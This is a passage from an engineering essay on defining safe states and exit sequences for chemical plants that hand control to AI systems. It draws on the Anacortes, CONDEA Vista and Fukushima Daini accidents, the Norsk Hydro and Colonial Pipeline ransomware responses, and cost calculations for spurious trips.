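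The reactor example also supports this view, because the plant can calculate how much heat its raw material will release but cannot easily discover the conditions in which someone else's model gives bad commands. If the supplier has no duty to disclose those conditions, the engineers have to design the safe states without knowing them.

The case for letting the operator choose the method is that lawmakers cannot know what each process needs. A rule that every stop must cut the power would suit a bench saw but not the reactor. Detailed rules also cost money and go out of date. The European Union justified the Omnibus partly by saying that compliance had become more burdensome than expected and that the old definition of a safety component risked covering too many systems.

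But operators do not always use this freedom well. At Formosa Plastics, for example, neither hazard review had covered cleaning. A rule that named cleaning might have prevented that omission, but a general duty to carry out a review would not have.

The law could require plants to define safe states but leave them the engineering decisions, such as the choice of valves, temperatures and amount of cold liquid. Before an AI system takes control, the operator would have to record a safe state for every operating condition, name the person responsible and show that the exit sequence had passed a test. The supplier would have to disclose known failure modes. An inspector could quickly see whether an entry was missing, but judging whether the chosen safe state was right would require someone who understood the process.

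## What happens when the safe state is worked out during the incident

If nobody has defined a safe state before something goes wrong, the people on shift have to choose one using whatever instruments still work. They may have days or only minutes to do it. Six people died at the Equilon oil refinery in Anacortes, Washington, in November 1998, even though the crew had more than a day to decide.

### The coke drum at Anacortes

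The refinery's delayed coker turned heavy, tar-like oil into petrol and fuel oil. The residue collected in tall drums and hardened into coke, a solid that resembles coal. Operators normally cooled a full drum with steam and then water, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 2001 bulletin *Management of Change*. The steam drove off leftover vapours and opened channels in the tarry mass for the water. Workers then opened the drum at both ends and cut out the coke.

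On 24 November, a storm cut the refinery's power. One drum was full and already cooling. The other had been filling for about an hour and was roughly 7 percent full. Power returned after two hours, but the refinery needed another ten hours to produce steam again. Meanwhile, the oil in the pipe to the partly filled drum cooled and began to solidify. When the operators had steam, they could not get it through the plugged pipe.

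In 1996, operators at the refinery had cooled a partly filled drum with water, and when they opened it, a torrent of water, heavy oil and coke poured out. An internal team recommended written procedures for cooling and emptying such drums, but nobody completed them. Remembering that incident, the process supervisor told the night shift to add no water this time and let the drum stand.

The next morning he met the operators to decide how to empty it. No engineer attended. The exposed part of the drum's bottom flange felt cool, and sensors on the outer wall read about 230 °F (110 °C), compared with 800 °F (about 430 °C) for a typical full drum. One operator suggested adding 100 barrels of water (16,000 litres), but the supervisor feared a repeat of 1996. The group concluded that the drum was not very hot inside and they could open it after injecting some steam. An operator connected a steam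 hose to the inlet pipe. The top of the pipe warmed up but the bottom stayed cool, so probably very little steam got through.

The crew took precautions against the hazards they expected. They kept the number of people small, and the workers who removed the bolts wore breathing apparatus. They lifted off the top cover, and then an operator lowered the bottom one on a hydraulic dolly. Hot vapour rushed out and burst into flames, killing the supervisor, an operator and four contractors.

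Only the material next to the wall had cooled. The core was still hot enough to keep breaking down the oil, which created a pocket of hot, volatile oil under pressure. Heat escapes slowly from such a mass because the time it needs grows with the square of the distance it travels. Suppose the outer 10 centimetres cooled in the 37 hours between the power cut and the fire. Heat from 50 centimetres deep would need about 25 times as long, or more than five weeks. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also concluded that a calculation would have given a cooling time of weeks.

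### The missing entry

The refinery needed an entry for "drum partly full, steam lost, inlet pipe plugged". The right-hand column below shows what that entry could have contained.

| Decision | What the crew relied on | What an entry could have specified |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the core was cool | A cool flange and sensors on the outer wall | A calculated waiting time, or a measurement inside the mass |
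| How to cool the drum | A steam hose on the plugged inlet pipe | A separate steam connection, with a minimum flow |
| When to open it | Agreement at the morning meeting | Approval by an engineer who had checked the calculation |
| Where to stand | At the dolly's controls, close to the drum | At controls a safe distance away |

Equilon did move the dolly's controls after the accident.

The closed drum had held its contents for a day and a half, and the crew could have left it shut while somebody calculated the cooling time. They opened it because they had no written condition for when opening was safe. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board says only that a procedure "might" have made the accident less likely. It also says the situation did not call for rapid decisions. Anacortes is therefore good evidence of the harm a missing entry can do, but we can learn little from it about time pressure.

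Adding an engineer to the crew would not necessarily have been enough. A few weeks earlier, a chemist and an engineer had helped plan an improvised operation at CONDEA Vista, a detergent-chemicals plant in Baltimore, and it ended in an explosion.

Sludge had plugged the bottom of a reactor. A chemist tested a sample and found that it reacted with water, releasing heat and an acidic gas. He and an engineer calculated that quickly adding a large surplus of water would absorb the heat. They watched the temperature reading rise by 5 to 10 °C and level off, and then went home. But the thermometer sat in a stagnant pipe and did not show the temperature of the reactor.

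The day supervisor then wrote a one-line instruction to clear the plug with steam. He meant a short burst, but the night supervisor thought he meant a continuous flow. Minutes after an operator turned on the steam, the reactor exploded, injuring four people and causing an estimated $13 million in damage.

A procedure for unplanned conditions would have helped at both sites, as would better experts. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommends extending management of change to abnormal situations. Under industry guidance quoted in its bulletin, staff write down what they want to do differently, why, for how long and with which protective measures, then get a manager's approval. A plant can use such a procedure for conditions missing from its list if the equipment stays stable long enough for staff to complete it.

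### What two companies stopped after a cyberattack

A cyberattack puts a company in much the same position as withdrawing an AI system's authority does. The equipment may work perfectly, but staff can no longer trust the computers connected to it. In 2019 and 2021, ransomware (malicious software that locks data until the victim pays) forced two large companies to decide quickly what to stop.

#### Norsk Hydro

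The attack on Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer active in 40 countries, began early on 19 March 2019. Two Hydro managers recall in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons* that the company immediately shut down all its network links and servers. Most factories could keep working for a time because production was not directly connected to the company's shared IT platform. The hydropower plants escaped the attack because Norwegian emergency rules had already required Hydro to keep their systems separate.

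Each plant's response depended on its equipment. Security Affairs reported that the potlines, which process molten aluminium and have to run around the clock, switched to manual operation, while some plants that shape the metal into finished goods stopped temporarily. A press can stand idle, but the contents of a potline would eventually solidify if it stopped. A company-wide rule to stop everything, or to keep everything running, would therefore have been wrong for one of them.

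According to Hydro, its extruded aluminium business suffered most, while its other businesses produced close to normal using labour-intensive manual procedures. The company put the total cost at around 800 million Norwegian kroner. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) found that the ransomware did not directly affect control systems, but that working without IT slowed and sometimes halted operations. Factories had lost their customer lists and order books, for example. A plant in Belgium carried on almost as usual because its sales manager distrusted the IT system and printed all the orders every Monday.

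Hydro had practised for a cyberattack, though not for one of this size. It discovered that it had automated some machines so thoroughly that no current employee had ever run them by hand. Retired employees came back to help. Halvor Molland, the company's head of communication, told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that restoring some manual controls made sense.

#### Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from the Gulf Coast to New York. Shortly before 5 am on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on one of its office systems. A control-centre supervisor ordered a shutdown, which staff began at about 5:55 am. By 6:10 am, they had shut down all 5,500 miles (8,900 km) of pipeline, according to *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021), the chief executive's statement to Congress.

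Colonial did not know where the attack had started or how far it had spread, and it wanted to keep the malware out of the network that controls the pipeline. Staff could act quickly because much of the decision had been made beforehand. Everyone at the company had the authority to stop work if they believed the safety of its systems was at risk, and employees had practised what to do. The safe state was also simple, because fuel standing in a pipe does not heat itself, unlike the mixture in the reactor.

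Getting the pipeline running again was much harder. Colonial began returning all its lines to service on the evening of 12 May, five days after the stop. Meanwhile, employees drove over 29,000 miles (47,000 km) to inspect the pipeline and collected readings by hand, because they could not see the control network. The pipeline normally supplied about 45 percent of the East Coast's fuel, and drivers panic-bought petrol, as Senator Rob Portman said at the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' hearing *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022).

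The US pipeline safety regulator, PHMSA, later alleged that Colonial had not tested its communication plan for manual operation at six locations. PHMSA also argued that the company's "ad-hoc approach" to a manual restart could have increased the risks to the pipeline, according to *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, a commentary by the law firm Vinson & Elkins. Blount defends the shutdown as the right decision. He and PHMSA could both be right, because a company can be well prepared to shut down a pipeline but poorly prepared to operate or restart it manually.

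### When the crew has only minutes

In some accidents there is no time for a meeting. Clarke describes one at the Williams chemical plant in Geismar, Louisiana, in 2013. A standby heat exchanger had been out of use for 16 months. Liquid propane had leaked into it unnoticed, and closed valves cut the exchanger off from the pressure relief system. A supervisor investigating a drop in the flow of hot water apparently opened the water valves to this exchanger. The propane heated up and expanded, and three minutes later the exchanger burst, killing him and an operator. The plant had no procedure for switching between its two exchangers.

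When the cooling-water pump in the example reactor fails, the mixture takes about 11 minutes to heat from the 90 °C trip point to the 110 °C limit, provided the reaction does not speed up. If an operator needs ten minutes to work out what is wrong and five to reach the cold-liquid valve, the mixture passes its limit before the valve opens. The cold liquid then takes another four minutes to have an effect.

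| Response that starts at 90 °C | Recognising the problem | Opening the valve | Cold liquid taking effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator works out what to do | 10 min | 5 min | 4 min | 19 min |
| Operator follows a written entry | 1 min | 5 min | 4 min | 10 min |
| Safety function acts automatically | 31 s | 10 s | 4 min | 4 min 41 s |

A written entry saves nine minutes because the operator no longer has to find the cause before acting. That is just enough if the heating rate stays constant, but a reaction that speeds up leaves only three minutes. For this condition, the plant therefore has to automate the entry as well as write it down, using the earlier trigger and the faster supply of cold liquid described above.

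Time pressure can make an operator's decision wrong as well as late. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) notes that an incorrect or delayed response can itself trigger an incident. An operator with two minutes to decide is more likely to act on the first explanation that fits than one with an hour, who can compare several explanations, ask a colleague and look for a reading that contradicts the explanation they favour.

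Suppose the operator assumes that the AI system has raised the feed rate. Shutting off the feed is then a sensible response, but it doesn't cool a batch that can still release 450 MJ of heat, so the operator loses more minutes waiting for the shutoff to work.

Many methods for estimating human reliability, meaning how likely people are to make such mistakes, come from the nuclear industry and assume that the chance of a failed diagnosis falls steeply as the available time grows. Estimates made for a nuclear control room may not fit a batch reactor with different alarms and staff, so the plant should time its own operators in simulator drills.

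The walk takes five of the 11 minutes and the cold liquid takes four, which leaves two for the diagnosis. If 18 of 20 operators found the right response within two minutes, the measured failure rate would be 10 percent. Even a safety function with the lowest integrity level has to fail less than 10 percent of the time, so the operators would just miss that requirement. With only 20 drills, the true failure rate could be around 30 percent. Operators are also faster in a drill than on an ordinary night because they know that something is about to happen.

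Clarke recommends testing operators on emergency procedures every year and holding drills so that each operator practises every main scenario at least once every three years. Testing and drills help most when the response is already written down, because without a written response a drill mainly measures how well people improvise.

### What an AI controller adds

None of these accidents or attacks involved an AI controller. The plants ran on people and conventional automation, so their lessons apply to AI-controlled equipment only by analogy. Improvisation will probably be harder with an AI system, for three reasons.

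*The operator has more to diagnose.* At Anacortes, the crew misjudged a drum whose history they knew. An operator who takes over from the reactor's AI system also has to find out what the AI was doing and whether its last commands made sense. The operator can't tell from the temperature alone how much heat the unreacted material in the batch could still release or how much cooling capacity is left.

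*Operators lose practice.* Norsk Hydro could call back pensioners who had run its machines by hand. A plant that has used an AI system for 20 years may have nobody left to call, and even if it did, a pensioner could not reach the reactor in 11 minutes. Hydro's experience shows that people lose skills with ordinary automation too, but the loss may go further with AI because plants use it for tasks that people used to do and conventional automation could not handle.

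*One model can run many sites.* Suppose a supplier discovers that its model underestimates unreacted heat, and ten plants use that model. All ten have to withdraw the model's authority at once and will probably phone the supplier for advice. If two engineers answer the calls and each call takes 20 minutes, the last two plants wait 80 minutes for an engineer. A similar queue formed for Waymo's robotaxis during the San Francisco power cut. With a written exit sequence, each plant can withdraw the model's authority without calling first.

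AI could also make an incident easier to handle. Early warnings like those from Honeywell's control-room assistant could nearly double the time the reactor's operators have to respond. But the operators could not rely on these warnings if they came from the system under suspicion, so the warning system should be separate from the AI controller.

### Improvisation that worked at Fukushima Daini

The strongest counterexample is the Fukushima Daini nuclear power station in Japan. All four of its reactors were running when the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, and they shut down automatically at 2:48 pm. The station is 12 kilometres from Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down, and it also suffered serious tsunami damage, according to *The Heroic Mission to Save Fukushima Daini* (2021).

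A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. At Daini, the systems that should have carried this heat to the sea failed, and so did the pumps for emergency core cooling. Kawamura (2016) describes how staff kept injecting water from storage tanks into the reactors while workers restored the heat-removal systems with temporary equipment. The last of the four reactors reached cold shutdown at 7:15 am on 15 March, according to TEPCO, the plant's owner.

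No existing procedure could have specified for the workers exactly which equipment the wave would destroy, so they had to improvise. A longer list of conditions would probably not have changed that. The workers rescued four nuclear reactors this way, which raises the question of whether a plant needs to work out every safe state in advance.

However, the people at Daini had to improvise only how to reach the safe state. They already knew their target, because cold shutdown is a defined state in which the chain reaction has stopped and the cooling water stays below boiling point. In the meantime, they could hold the reactors in an intermediate state by keeping water flowing into them. The crew at Anacortes had to decide both what counted as a safe drum and how to make the drum safe.

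Daini also had advantages that the batch reactor lacks. The work took about 88 hours, compared with the 11 minutes available in the batch reactor. Residual heat in a nuclear reactor falls to less than 1 percent of full power within about a day of shutdown, whereas a runaway chemical reaction releases heat faster and faster until its raw material runs short. One outside power line also kept supplying the site, according to TEPCO's *Chronology of Main Events at Fukushima Daini Nuclear Power Station Unit 1*.

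The staff at Daiichi also knew that they had to reach cold shutdown, but knowing the target didn't help much because they had lost nearly all their power and many of their instruments. Engineers cannot foresee every kind of damage, so they should define the target state for each condition and provide spare ways to reach it, such as connections for mobile pumps. Where a delay of minutes matters, they should write out and automate the whole exit sequence.

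### How likely must an accident be for the work to pay?

Defining safe states in advance costs money even if no incident ever happens. A plant can compare this cost with the loss it hopes to avoid:

break-even probability = cost of the work ÷ loss avoided

Suppose the reactor's review and write-up take about 500 hours at 100 dollars each, and the specification, programming and tests cost another 150,000 dollars. The total is 200,000 dollars. If an accident would cost 4.5 million dollars in repairs and lost production, the break-even probability is:

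200,000 ÷ 4,500,000 = 4.4 percent

The work pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such an accident by more than 4.4 percentage points over the reactor's life. By this calculation, cutting the risk from 10 percent to 4 percent would be worth the money, but cutting it from 3 percent to 1 percent would not. Over 20 years, a reduction of 4.4 percentage points corresponds to one avoided accident in about 450 years of operation. No plant can measure such a rate on one reactor, so managers have to judge whether the work would reduce the risk by that much, and the calculation can't confirm their judgment.

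The answer also changes a good deal with what they count:

| Assumption | Cost | Loss avoided | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic estimate | 200,000 | 4.5 million | 4.4% |
| Upkeep of 10,000 a year for 20 years added | 400,000 | 4.5 million | 8.9% |
| Damage as at CONDEA Vista, in 1998 dollars | 200,000 | 13 million | 1.5% |
| One death added, valued at 10 million | 200,000 | 14.5 million | 1.4% |

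The basic estimate leaves out deaths and injuries, which are the main reason for having safe states. It also leaves out harm to neighbours, the chance that one accident spreads to other reactors, and the lower cost per reactor when a company can reuse the work. Counting these would strengthen the case for the work, but the estimate also omits upkeep and the cost of unnecessary shutdowns, which would weaken it. A plant can use the calculation to decide how much to do beyond its legal duties, but a poor result does not release it from those duties.

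### The cost of spurious trips

A spurious trip is a shutdown that a safety function triggers when no hazard is present. If a faulty flow meter wrongly shows that the reactor's cooling water has stopped, the safety function releases 2,300 kg of cold liquid into a good batch and ruins it. At 30,000 dollars a batch, one such trip every two years costs 300,000 dollars over 20 years. Adding this to the 200,000 dollars for the original work raises the break-even probability from 4.4 to 11 percent.

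A needless stop can also be dangerous because the plant then has to restart. In the large losses that Clarke examined, start-up was by far the most common trigger among transitions of this kind. CCPS's *Startup Hazards* (2005) lists start-up risks that apply after any unplanned stop: valves may be in the wrong position, operators may be tired, and managers may be impatient to resume production.

In 2005, CCPS counted 38 major incidents that the US Chemical Safety Board had investigated since 1998. Three happened during start-ups of continuous equipment and caused 22 deaths, 15 of them presumably at the Texas City refinery earlier that year. These three were only about 8 percent of the incidents, but they don't include start-ups of batch processes.

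Suppose the reactor's safety function prevents one runaway every 100 years, and one restart in 2,000 leads to an equally serious accident. With two spurious trips a year, the restarts cause an accident about once in 1,000 years, which cancels a tenth of the benefit, and with 20 a year they cancel all of it.

Engineers can avoid most spurious trips by fitting three flow meters and acting only when two of them agree. Suppose each meter gives a false signal once in ten years and a technician repairs it within three days. One of the three then fails about every 3.3 years. The chance that either of the other two also fails during those three days is:

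2 × 0.1 × (3 ÷ 365) = 0.16 percent

Two meters would therefore trip the reactor by mistake only about once in 2,000 years. Mistaken trips would be more frequent in practice, because a shared power supply or dirty cooling water can cause all three meters to give false readings at once. The arrangement still protects the batch when one meter fails to detect a real loss of flow.

The plant can also reduce the losses from a false alarm by choosing a milder response when there is time for one. Clarke recommends that companies never penalise operators for shutting down a unit when the situation has become too ambiguous for comfort. Managers will find this easier to accept if an operator who doubts the AI system can hand the batch to the fallback controller, losing some output, instead of flooding the vessel with cold liquid.
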